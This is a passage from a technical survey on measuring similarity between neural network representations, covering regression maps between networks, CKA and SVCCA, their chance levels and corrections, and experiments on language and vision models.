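| Second network's features | Reordering neurons | Rotations | Linear, Lipschitz constant at most 1 | All linear maps | All functions |
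|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b, a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (a, b) turned by 45 degrees | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (a, b/3) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (a, 3b) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| (a, (b² − 1)/√2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two unrelated features | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each class contains the one to its left, so the lowest loss never rises and the uniform gap C never falls as we move right. The held-out loss of a fitted map can rise or fall, because the lowest loss may fall while the estimation error usually grows.

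Some losses exceed 1 because a rotation cannot shrink its output when there is nothing to predict. In the fifth row, the rotation can match a perfectly, but it must still map b to a nonzero output, and the resulting error cancels the benefit. Many studies therefore allow a scale factor along with the rotation.

Measures that fit no map have a similar ordering. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) call one test of alignment stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. They argue that differences in test strength explain why several studies reached conflicting conclusions about the same pretrained models. Some tests can't be ranked this way, and neither can some classes of map. For example, the linear maps that pass 100 features through ten numbers include no rotations of those features, so neither class contains the other.

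### Single neurons and rotations

The strictest regression pairs each neuron in one network with one neuron in the other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that finding the best pairing is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. An algorithm can solve it exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For networks of different widths, Wu and colleagues use soft matching, which lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners.

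If the two networks have equal widths and the map can only reorder neurons, a low held-out loss is strong evidence of similarity. For example, if a neuron in one network responds to car wheels, its partner in the other should respond to them too.

If only rotations are allowed, the loss also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Rotations preserve all distances and angles between inputs, so a low held-out loss means that both networks arrange the inputs in the same shape. Findings about clusters of inputs in one network then apply to the other, but findings about single neurons may not. Finding the rotation that brings Y1 closest to Y2 is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its solution is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Y1ᵀY2.

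*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) uses only rotations because a general linear map can absorb differences in scale and covariance. It pads the shorter vectors with zeros so that all have the same number of dimensions. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses rotations when the representations have equal widths and ridge regression when they don't. It recommends a low-capacity map, on the grounds that "alignment is coordinate correction, not new learning".

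*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compares three classes of maps on the same pairs of independently trained models. It reports the average distance between prediction and target, divided by the diameter of the target representation.

| Pair | Reordering neurons | Rotation and scaling | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
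| Masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden parts of images | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For the language models and the classifiers, most of the improvement comes from allowing rotations, in line with McCann's result for copies of the smaller Pythia-70m. For the autoencoders, a linear map removes another two thirds of the error. The errors are in-sample, so the linear map's extra coefficients may account for part of its advantage.

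In theory, the appropriate class of maps should depend on the layer. The last hidden layer of a language model feeds a linear output head. If we multiply that layer's vectors by an invertible matrix and the head by its inverse, the model's outputs stay the same, so the outputs determine the representation at best up to an invertible linear map. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove that if training determines the model's outputs, representations agree up to a rotation and an error. The error is small if the later layers barely distort local distances. In the table, linear maps improve on rotations most for the autoencoders, whereas this theory suggests they should do so for the language models.

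However, the axes are not completely arbitrary. Independent component analysis looks for directions in which a network's features are as statistically independent as possible, without using the other network. When Nelson and colleagues applied it before matching single features, the error fell from 0.219 to 0.202 for the language models and from 0.197 to 0.145 for the autoencoders. These reductions are 25% and 59% of those achieved by the best rotation.

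### Linear maps

Capping the Lipschitz constant at 1 allows maps that shrink or discard directions but not maps that amplify them. In the table, such a map can turn b into b/3 but not into 3b. Under this cap, a low held-out loss shows that the first network represents what the second represents, and at least as strongly.

Without the cap, a linear map can also amplify a feature that is barely present. If the first network contains b/1,000 and the second contains b, multiplying by 1,000 gives a perfect prediction. Yet two images that are far apart in the second network may be almost indistinguishable in the first, and the map also multiplies any noise in the first network by 1,000. A low held-out loss shows only that the second network's features are linearly readable from the first. This is enough to transfer linear tools, such as the probes and refusal directions of Armstrong and colleagues.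 Affine maps also add a constant, so differences in offset don't affect the loss.

Williams and colleagues describe a gradual transition between rotations and unrestricted linear maps. Before finding the best rotation, they equalise the variances of each representation's main directions to an adjustable degree. Without equalisation, only rotations and offsets leave their distance unchanged, but with full equalisation, every invertible linear map does.

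Ridge regression also lies between the two, because its penalty makes amplification expensive. Suppose that a source feature has variance v and determines a target feature exactly, up to a factor. With a penalty λ on the squared coefficient, the fitted map misses a share

(λ/(v + λ))²

of the target's variance. For λ = 0.1, this is less than 1% when v = 1 but 83% when v = 0.01. A low loss under a substantial penalty therefore shows that the target depends on strong features of the source. (The size of the penalty matters only relative to the features' units, so studies should standardise the features before comparing pairs.)

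A low-rank map passes the source representation through a small number k of intermediate values. If its held-out loss is low, k shared directions account for most of the target's variance. Differences in low-variance directions have little effect on this loss, even if a task depends on those directions.

### Nonlinear maps

Nonlinear maps can undo almost any difference between two representations. If the first network gives every input a different vector y1, then y1 determines the input, which in turn determines the second network's vector y2. Some function therefore maps y1 exactly to y2, so the lowest loss over all functions is zero, whatever the second network computes. This holds even if the first network is untrained and has random weights. The lowest loss can be above zero only if the first network has lost information about the input.

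Pairs with no approximation error can still differ in how many samples the regression needs to reach a low held-out loss. De Andrade and colleagues' idea of measuring the difficulty of learning makes most sense for these pairs, although the relevant quantity is the gap of the fitted map, not C.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* about maps between a network and an algorithm. Researchers test such maps by replacing part of a network's activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network and any algorithm have a nonlinear map between them that passes every such test.

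Sutter and colleagues tested models on indirect-object identification, in which a model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" and must supply "Anna". With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights passed 100% of the tests even though they cannot do the task, so the success must have come from the map. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect result, so the complexity a map needs may be more informative than its final accuracy. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy.

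### Picking the wrong model

Linear maps are much less flexible, but they can also hide differences. Wu and colleagues compared families of vision models by subtracting the average similarity across families from the average similarity within them, then dividing by the typical spread. The result was 3.59 for soft matching, 2.96 for rotations and 2.09 for linear maps. Wu and colleagues leave open whether linear maps erase real differences or the families share most of their linearly readable information.

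Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used a test with a known right answer. They started from 4.5 million human judgments of which of three photographs was the odd one out. For each of 20 vision models, they fitted a linear map so that similarities between the transformed vectors predicted these choices.

One of the fitted models then generated artificial judgments with as much randomness as the human ones. All 20 models, including the one that generated the data, learned new linear maps from these judgments. The model with the best predictions on new images won. Avitan and Golan ran 600 such contests for each data set size, and each model generated the data in 30 of them.

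By chance, the right model would win 5% of the time. It won less than 20% of contests with a few thousand judgments, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million. The contests used held-out images, so a low training loss cannot explain the wrong winners. Reducing every model to 500 features did not help, so differences in the number of coefficients are not the main cause.

The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP often won when another model had generated the data. The correct model tended to do worse against its rivals if the original linear map had greatly changed its distances between images, or if its transformed vectors varied in many directions.

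Avitan and Golan also varied the flexibility of the maps, from no fitting, to one weight per feature, to a full matrix. More flexible maps predicted the human judgments better but identified the right model less often. A researcher who chose the class with the lowest held-out loss would therefore choose the one that is worst at telling models apart.

The problem may be milder for regression between two networks, because a vector of activations contains far more information than a choice among three photographs, and people's choices are noisy. Avitan and Golan cite an earlier study in which cross-validated linear regression identified most but not all models from noise-free activations. The percentages also depend on the candidate models. With ten more of them, the right one won only about 70% of contests, even with 4.2 million judgments.

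### The two directions of a regression

Suppose the first network has three independent features of equal variance, a, b and c, and the second has only a. The first predicts the second perfectly. No function of the second can recover b or c, so two thirds of the first network's variance remains unexplained.

The output of a linear map from D2 features can vary in at most D2 directions, so its loss is at least the target's variance outside the D2 directions in which the target varies most. If the target network has 4,096 independent features of equal variance, a linear map from 1,024 features misses at least 75% of the variance. But if 500 directions contain 95% of the target's variance, this lower bound is at most 5%, and the narrow network might predict the wide one almost as well as the reverse.

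The losses in the two directions can differ even when the networks have equal widths. In the fifth row of the table, a function of (a, b) gives the second network's features exactly. In the opposite direction, b² does not determine the sign of b, so even the best function leaves half of the variance unexplained.

Fitting a rotation gives the same error in both directions, because rotations preserve lengths and the class contains the inverse of each one. Williams and colleagues show that any class with these properties gives a proper distance if it also contains every composition of its maps. The R² of a linear regression, by contrast, depends on which network is the target. However, the error under rotation doesn't show which network contains the other. If we extend the single feature a to (a, 0, 0), the best rotation between it and (a, b, c) has a squared error of 2 in both directions. Studies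 that fit linear maps should report both directions.

### Linear maps between language models

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted affine maps from the final hidden layer of one language model to that of another. In their first experiments, they trained a classifier on the target model's vectors, then tested it on mapped vectors from the source model. Across 16 combinations of models and data sets, accuracy fell by at most 5.8 percentage points. On DBpedia, which sorts texts into 14 categories, it fell by at most 0.3 points. But a classifier with 14 categories depends on at most 14 directions in the representation, so its accuracy can stay high even if the regression loss is high in the other directions.

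Generating text is harder because the output head must select from thousands of tokens at every step. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps on 4,000 examples and used the target's output head to produce the source model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 test questions.

| Source → target's output head | Source alone | Target alone | Combination |
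|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Llama3-8B → Llama3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama3.2-1B → Llama3-8B | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama3.2-1B | 70 | 42 | 69 |
| Llama3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that mapping works much better from strong models to weak ones. Much of this asymmetry arises because the head can only use information present in the source's representation. Strong sources stayed within 2 points of their own scores, so the weaker model's head was hardly a limitation. Weak sources also lost 6 to 14 points relative to their own scores, which this limit does not explain. The size of this extra loss is uncertain, because each score is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about 5 points, and a second test of Llama3-8B with Qwen's head gave 58 instead of 48.

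Width does not explain the asymmetry. Qwen2.5-7B's vectors have 3,584 numbers and Llama3-8B's have 4,096, yet the combination worked better when Qwen2.5-7B, the narrower model, was the source.

The two models' tokenisers also had a strong influence. Among 23 pairs whose source had at least 4 billion parameters, the share of tokens that matched in position correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the generated text. This share was at least 0.67 in pairs with good results and at most 0.24 in the failures. When tokenisers split a text differently, the paired vectors may come from different points in it and be used to predict different next tokens, a mismatch that a linear map cannot correct.

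#### Depth

Gorbett and Jana also mapped earlier layers between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, the combined models answered no questions correctly. They take this as evidence that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers.

The test does not establish this, because the mapped vectors seem to have gone straight to the target's output head, which normally receives last-layer vectors. The target's own middle-layer vectors might well have failed in that head too. Armstrong and colleagues' maps did work at the middle layer, so useful linear relations exist there.

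Gorbett and Jana also write that the middle layers fit the training pairs to machine precision. With 1.55 million token pairs and at most 4,096 features, such a fit would require an exact linear relation between the models. Machine precision more likely describes how accurately the software solved the regression equations.

#### The data for fitting the map

In another experiment, Gorbett and Jana fitted maps on general text and then tested them with classifiers for specific tasks. Their results vary a lot, although they describe the relation between two models as largely independent of the task. On news topics, the mapped vectors gave 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 92% to 93% for a classifier trained on the target's full data set. On question types, they gave only 58% to 66%, compared with 95% to 97%. Adding 128 examples from the task raised this to between 81% and 87%. As in the experiments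 of Armstrong and colleagues, a map fitted on one kind of text can miss directions that matter for another.

#### Smaller models

A small independent study from 2026 compared linear maps of different ranks, using six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from four families. The researcher fitted the maps on 10,000 general texts. From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, a map of rank 4 transferred a topic classifier with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. At rank 128, the accuracy was 97%, close to the 98.6% of the larger model's own classifier.

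Predicting the next token required a higher-rank map. Within the Llama family, a linear readout was 19% accurate with a rank-4 map, 51% with a rank-256 map and 59% with full ridge regression, compared with 63% for the larger model's own readout. A rank-128 map could therefore be clearly inadequate for next-token prediction even when it was almost perfect for another purpose.

From Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same methods worked poorly. Topic classification reached 71%, sentiment classification stayed near 50%, and next-token accuracy was 5%. The low next-token accuracy partly reflects disagreement between the models, since Gemma's own predictions matched the test's target tokens for Qwen only 10% of the time. Maps fitted on the topic data did worse than maps fitted on general text, which suggests overfitting. The study tested only one pair across families on these tasks, but its results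 agree with those of Gorbett and Jana, who found poor text generation whenever the source model had fewer than 4 billion parameters.

### A distance that uses both directions

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, combine the two directions into one number. Let H1 and H2 be the representations, and let ‖·‖ be the root-mean-square length over the inputs. The distance is

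d(H1, H2) = max( inf ‖A H1 − H2‖, inf ‖H1 − B H2‖ ),

where A and B range over linear maps with an operator norm of at most 1. (For a linear map, the operator norm is the same as the Lipschitz constant.) Each infimum is the best approximation error in one direction, and the distance is the larger of the two. It is small only if each network predicts the other well.

This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, d(H1, H3) ≤ d(H1, H2) + d(H2, H3). To prove it, take any allowed map P from the second representation to the first and any allowed map S from the third to the second. Their combination PS also has a norm of at most 1, so the class contains it. Then

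‖H1 − PS H3‖

≤ ‖H1 − P H2‖ + ‖P(H2 − S H3)‖

≤ ‖H1 − P H2‖ + ‖H2 − S H3‖.

The last step holds because P does not lengthen any vector. Choosing P and S to minimise the two errors shows that the best error from the third representation to the first is at most d(H1, H2) + d(H2, H3). The same argument in the opposite direction gives the same bound for the best error from the first to the third, and therefore for the larger of the two.

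Without the cap on the norm, the triangle inequality can fail. Let u and w be uncorrelated features of variance 1, and compare three networks whose only features are u, u/10 and w/10. With free linear maps, the distance is 0 between u and u/10 and 0.1 between u/10 and w/10, but 1 between u and w/10, which violates the inequality. With the cap, these distances are 0.9, 0.1 and 1, and the inequality holds.

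By the triangle inequality, two networks that are both close to a third are also close to each other, which helps when sorting many networks into groups. But networks that differ only in scale, such as u and u/10, are no longer equivalent.

The cap resembles the one de Andrade and colleagues use for their upper bound, but Sun and Toneva's distance measures a level of loss, while C measures a gap. In the earlier example, C was worse for an exact copy than for a constant feature of 100, but Sun and Toneva's distance is 0 for the copy and about 98 for the constant. This distance does not tend to zero as the sample grows unless the representations match.

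### Congruity

Sun and Toneva want to find out whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first identifying the algorithm. A raw distance is hard to interpret because two networks can use the same algorithm and still have different representations. Their Congruity score therefore compares the distance between two networks with the distances between variants of the same network.

To create variants, they alter components that have no effect on the network's behaviour in the task. Each of n rounds then includes two comparisons. One checks whether a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of the first than to a variant of the second. The other does the same with the networks exchanged. If s is the total number of times that the answer is yes, then

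Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is close to n and Congruity is close to 1. When variants of the same network are always closer, s = 2n and Congruity is 0.

#### Transformers with known algorithms

For the first test, Sun and Toneva hard-coded six algorithms as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting. Each algorithm decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

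Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm and lower between models with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore distinguished models that behaved nearly the same and reflected how closely their algorithms were related.

#### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then applied the score to indirect-object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this and that Pythia models of all sizes use another. With ten variants per model and 200 sentences, Congruity averaged 0.13 across the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so the agreement within families was not limited to models of one size. Some pairs from different families scored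 relatively high, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia gives weaker evidence than the test with hard-coded algorithms, because they differ in training data and other design choices as well as in their circuits. Any of these differences could separate their representations. A stronger test would include two models from the same family with different circuits, or two from different families with the same circuit.

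Sun and Toneva prove that a large distance between representations rules out closely equivalent algorithms, provided that the models' outputs are similar and that small changes in a circuit cause only small changes in its representation. A small distance is less conclusive, because Sun and Toneva's upper bound on the difference between two algorithms also includes a term for how much the networks that implement each algorithm can vary. This term can be large even when the distance is zero.

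Congruity also depends on how the researcher creates the variants. If the alterations are tiny, a network's variants will almost always be closer to each other than to another network's variants, and Congruity will be near 0 even for two networks that use the same algorithm. Results from different studies are therefore comparable only if the variants differ by similar amounts.

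## How CKA and SVCCA relate to regression between representations

Many studies compare networks using CKA or SVCCA rather than regression. Both methods condense the similarity of two representations into one number, usually between 0 and 1. They are computed much like linear regression, and differ from it mainly in how much weight they give to the directions of high and low variance in each representation.

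### Calculating the measures

CKA and SVCCA start by centring the data, which means subtracting each feature's average over the sample. For example, suppose the first network represents four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The second network has a single feature, a copy of the first network's first feature, with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1. Every feature already averages zero, so centring leaves the data unchanged.

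#### Linear CKA

Linear CKA compares the networks through their pairwise similarities between inputs.

1. For each network, calculate the dot product of every pair of input vectors. This gives two N × N similarity matrices, Y1Y1ᵀ and Y2Y2ᵀ.
2. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products.
3. Divide the sum by the length of each matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

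In the example, the products add up to 16 and the lengths are 5.66 and 4, so CKA is 16/(5.66 × 4) = 0.71, whichever network comes first. A regression predicts the second network from the first with an R² of 1, but the first from the second with an R² of 0.5.

The link to regression comes from an identity that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used to introduce CKA as a measure for neural networks. The sum in step 2 equals the sum of the squared entries of Y2ᵀY1, which are proportional to the covariances between the two networks' features. With ‖·‖ for the Frobenius norm,

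CKA = ‖Y2ᵀY1‖² / (‖Y1ᵀY1‖ ‖Y2ᵀY2‖).

For linear CKA, comparing pairs of inputs gives the same result as comparing pairs of features. Nonlinear versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and nonlinear versions in most experiments.

#### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one linear combination of each network's features such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then repeats this, requiring each new pair to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower network has features.

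All the correlations come from one matrix calculation, which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out in detail. Let S11 and S22 be the covariance matrices of the two networks' features, and S12 the matrix of covariances between them. The canonical correlations are the singular values of

S11^(−1/2) S12 S22^(−1/2).

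The outer factors rescale each representation so that every direction has a variance of 1. A direction that barely varied before the rescaling then counts as much as one that accounted for most of the variance.

Geometrically, each feature is a vector with N entries, one per input, and the features of one network span a subspace of N-dimensional space. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) explains that the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two networks' subspaces. Studies usually report the mean of the correlations or of their squares. In the example, the second network has only one feature, so there is a single canonical correlation, and it is 1.

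#### SVCCA

Since CCA treats all directions equally, directions that contain only noise can dominate the average correlation. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore keeps only the top principal components needed to explain a fixed share of each representation's variance, typically 99%, then applies CCA to those and averages the correlations.

Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had settled, and took this as a sign that the corresponding directions were noise. Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA, keeps every correlation and weights it by how much of the original activations its direction accounts for.

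### One formula with different weights

A principal component analysis describes a representation as a set of directions. Direction i of the first network has a strength λᵢ, proportional to its variance, and a vector uᵢ that contains each input's position along it, scaled to length 1. Write λ′ⱼ and u′ⱼ for the second network. The squared overlap

oᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)²

is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along the two directions. All three measures are weighted sums of these overlaps:

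CKA = Σ λᵢ λ′ⱼ oᵢⱼ / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ λ′ⱼ²)

R² for predicting Y2 from Y1 = Σ λ′ⱼ oᵢⱼ / Σ λ′ⱼ

mean squared canonical correlation = Σ oᵢⱼ / (number of features in the narrower network).

Regression weights the overlap between a source direction and a target direction by the variance of the target direction only. The source direction's variance has no effect because a linear map can scale up a weak direction as much as necessary. CKA weights each overlap by both variances, and CCA weights all overlaps equally. SVCCA drops the low-variance directions and weights the rest equally, although it usually averages the correlations rather than their squares.

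The weights can change the result completely. In the table, a, b and c are independent features with variance 1. The values are for unlimited data, and R² is the same in both directions.

| Networks | CKA | R² | Mean squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3a, b) and (3a, c) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| (3a, b) and (3c, b) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 equally strong features, and the same features with one multiplied by 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
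| One shared feature with variance 100, and 900 unshared features with variance 1 in each network | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

CCA gives the same score whether a pair shares its strong feature or its weak one. The last two rows show that CKA and regression can disagree in either direction. The third pair has a low CKA even though an exact linear map exists between its members. The last pair has a high CKA, but a linear map misses 90% of the variance.

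Kornblith and colleagues also show that if ridge penalties are added to CCA and the result is suitably normalised, increasing the penalties moves the measure from CCA to regression and then to CKA. Regression R² is a weighted average of the squared canonical correlations, with weights that depend on how much of the target each canonical variable accounts for. Projection-weighted CCA uses very similar weights, so it is closer to regression than to plain CCA.

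### Changes that leave a measure the same

The weights also determine which changes to a representation affect each measure. The last row of the next table covers linear maps with a capped Lipschitz constant.

| Measure | Rotation | Multiplying all features by the same number | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Changes |
| R² of linear regression | Same | Same | Same if applied to the source, changes if applied to the target |
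| CCA | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same only if it keeps the same directions |
| Uniform gap | Same | Changes | Changes |

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should be invariant to all invertible linear maps. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because the next layer's weights can undo such a map.

Kornblith and colleagues object that such a change affects training. Gradient descent learns faster along strong directions, and networks with different random starting points tend to develop similar strong directions. A measure that ignores strength misses this similarity. The argument is convincing if we want to know whether two networks organise their inputs alike, but less so if we want to know whether a later layer could use one network's features in place of the other's, because that layer could learn to amplify a weak feature.

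### Differences from the uniform gap

Unlike CKA and SVCCA, the uniform gap C, which de Andrade and colleagues propose as a compatibility score, depends on the direction of prediction and on the units of the features. C also compares a sample with the population, whereas researchers usually compute CKA and SVCCA on a single sample with no held-out test. As the sample grows, CKA and SVCCA approach values that describe the relation between the networks, but C approaches zero for every pair, provided that the function class has a suitable cap.

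In the earlier example with a single feature, C was 1.5 for an exact copy, 6 for a copy ten times larger, and 1, its best value, for a constant feature. CKA and CCA are 1 for both copies and undefined for the constant feature, because it has no variance.

C was 0 for both a constant shift of length 50 and random noise of length 50 when the only allowed map was the identity. With enough data, CKA is 1 for the shift and close to 0 for the noise, if the noise is much larger than the spread of the original vectors.

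### Scores of unrelated representations

With 500 unrelated features and 1,000 samples, the training R² was 0.50 although the held-out R² was −1.00. CKA and CCA have a similar problem when they are computed without a held-out test. To find their values in the corresponding case, suppose that two unrelated networks each have d = 500 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and that N = 1,000.

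#### CKA

Each entry of Y2ᵀY1 is a sum of N products of independent numbers, so its square averages N. There are d² entries, so the numerator of CKA is about d²N.

For the denominator, Y1ᵀY1 has d diagonal entries, each a sum of N squares, and their squares average N² + 2N. The squares of the other d(d − 1) entries average N. The total is dN(N + d + 1). The second network gives the same total, so the product of the two lengths is also about dN(N + d + 1). Dividing gives

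CKA ≈ d / (N + d + 1) = 500/1,501 ≈ 0.33.

Centring changes the result only slightly. If the features have unequal variances, we can replace d by an effective number of directions,

r = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are now the population variances. This number is 500 when all directions are equally strong and close to 1 when one dominates. For two unrelated networks with 500 features but only 20 effective directions, CKA would be about 0.02. The chance level therefore depends on the shape of the representations as well as on their width.

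#### CCA

The first network's features span a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space. By symmetry, projecting any fixed vector onto such a subspace preserves half its squared length on average. The mean squared canonical correlation is therefore d/N = 0.5, the same as the training R².

Calculating the mean correlation requires the whole distribution of correlations. Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the exact distribution for independent Gaussian features, and in this case the squared correlations are distributed symmetrically about 0.5. With this many features, the angles between the two subspaces are spread almost evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. The correlations are the cosines of these angles, so their mean is about 2/π, or 0.64. Some of the angles are almost zero, so the best-matched combinations of features have a correlation above 0.999 even though the networks are unrelated.

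For larger samples, the values in the last column come from the limiting distribution in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017), which goes back to Wachter.

| Samples | CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

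The mean correlation falls much more slowly than the other two because it does not square the correlations. On 10,000 samples, 500 unrelated features produce a mean canonical correlation of 0.19, which could be mistaken for weak similarity.

CCA's chance level is the same for any non-degenerate covariances, so unlike CKA's, it does not fall when variance is uneven across directions. SVCCA can lower the chance level by keeping fewer directions. If it kept only 50 from each network, the mean squared correlation expected by chance on 1,000 samples would be 0.05.

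#### More features than samples

CCA cannot measure similarity when a network has as many linearly independent features as there are samples, N. The features then span the whole N-dimensional space, which contains every feature of the other network, so all the canonical correlations are 1. For the same reason, a linear regression from these features to the other network's features fits every sample exactly.

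The problem begins earlier, when the widths of the two networks add up to more than N. Two 600-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space must share at least 200 dimensions, so at least 200 canonical correlations are exactly 1. Comparing two language models with 4,096 features each would require more than 8,192 samples to avoid these forced correlations, and far more to keep the chance level low.

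Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unchanged by all invertible linear maps has this problem. When two representations both have N independent features on N samples, some invertible map turns one into the other, whatever the networks compute, so the measure must give both the same score. Convolutional networks can easily exceed this limit because some of their layers have more neurons than the training set has images. Wu and colleagues left SVCCA out of the brain-scan part of their comparison for the same reason, since the scans had far more measurement points than images.

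### Correcting for chance

Part of CKA's chance level comes from comparing each input with itself. An input always resembles itself, so the diagonals of both similarity matrices are large and add to the apparent agreement. Debiased CKA uses estimates that leave out these comparisons. It averages about 0 for unrelated networks and can be slightly negative.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tested uncorrected and debiased CKA on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 samples. One matrix had 1,024 features, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. If we extend the calculation above to unequal widths, uncorrected CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. The experiment confirmed that uncorrected CKA depends strongly on width, and debiasing removed this dependence.

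Uncorrected CKA can rise when the relation between two representations gets weaker. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a representation increased uncorrected CKA, as did breaking the correspondence between inputs. Noise may have this effect because noise of equal strength in all directions raises the effective number of directions, which raises the chance level according to its formula.

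Chance agreement also inflates the scores of related networks. Suppose each of the second network's 500 features has 80% of its variance from a different one of the first network's features and 20% from noise. CKA is 0.8 with unlimited data but about 0.87 on 1,000 samples, because the noise contributes a fifth of the chance level of 0.33. The shuffling correction of Gröger and colleagues subtracts the chance level and rescales, which gives

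(0.87 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.8.

#### Do larger models converge?

Gröger and colleagues used their correction to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 proposal that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even across text and images. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images, with ratios of features to samples from 0.19 to 8. At a ratio of 8, two unrelated networks with equally strong directions would have a CKA of 0.89.

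CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by ability fell from 0.86 before correction to 0.45 after it. The correlation for the fit under the best rotation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that checks whether inputs have the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks. The chance level of this measure is only 10/1,023, about 1%, and does not depend on width.

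Much of the apparent convergence was therefore an artefact of wide, deep models and a small sample. But a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and the nearest-neighbour result supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are close, but not in the distances between them.

#### Sampling neurons as well as inputs

Brain recordings include only some of the neurons in a region, which introduces another bias. Even debiased CKA compares each recorded neuron with itself in its denominator, which makes the denominator too large and CKA too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) provides a correction and points out that the numerator is also biased when both data sets contain the same neurons, as in a comparison of repeated trials.

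Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove its bias completely. They study a related distance, the average squared difference between the two centred similarity matrices, which does have an unbiased estimator. The estimation error for this distance depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons but not directly on the complexity of the inputs. In recordings from macaque visual cortex and in trained networks, adding only inputs or only neurons eventually stopped reducing the error, so they recommend using roughly equal numbers of both.

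This distance is not normalised, so it does not have CKA's ratio and changes with the scale of the activations. The uniform gap also depends on this scale, but this distance measures a difference between the two networks and does not vanish as the sample grows.

### Tests with known answers

To choose among the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. Under a good measure, this should be the layer in the same position.

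| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| R² of linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
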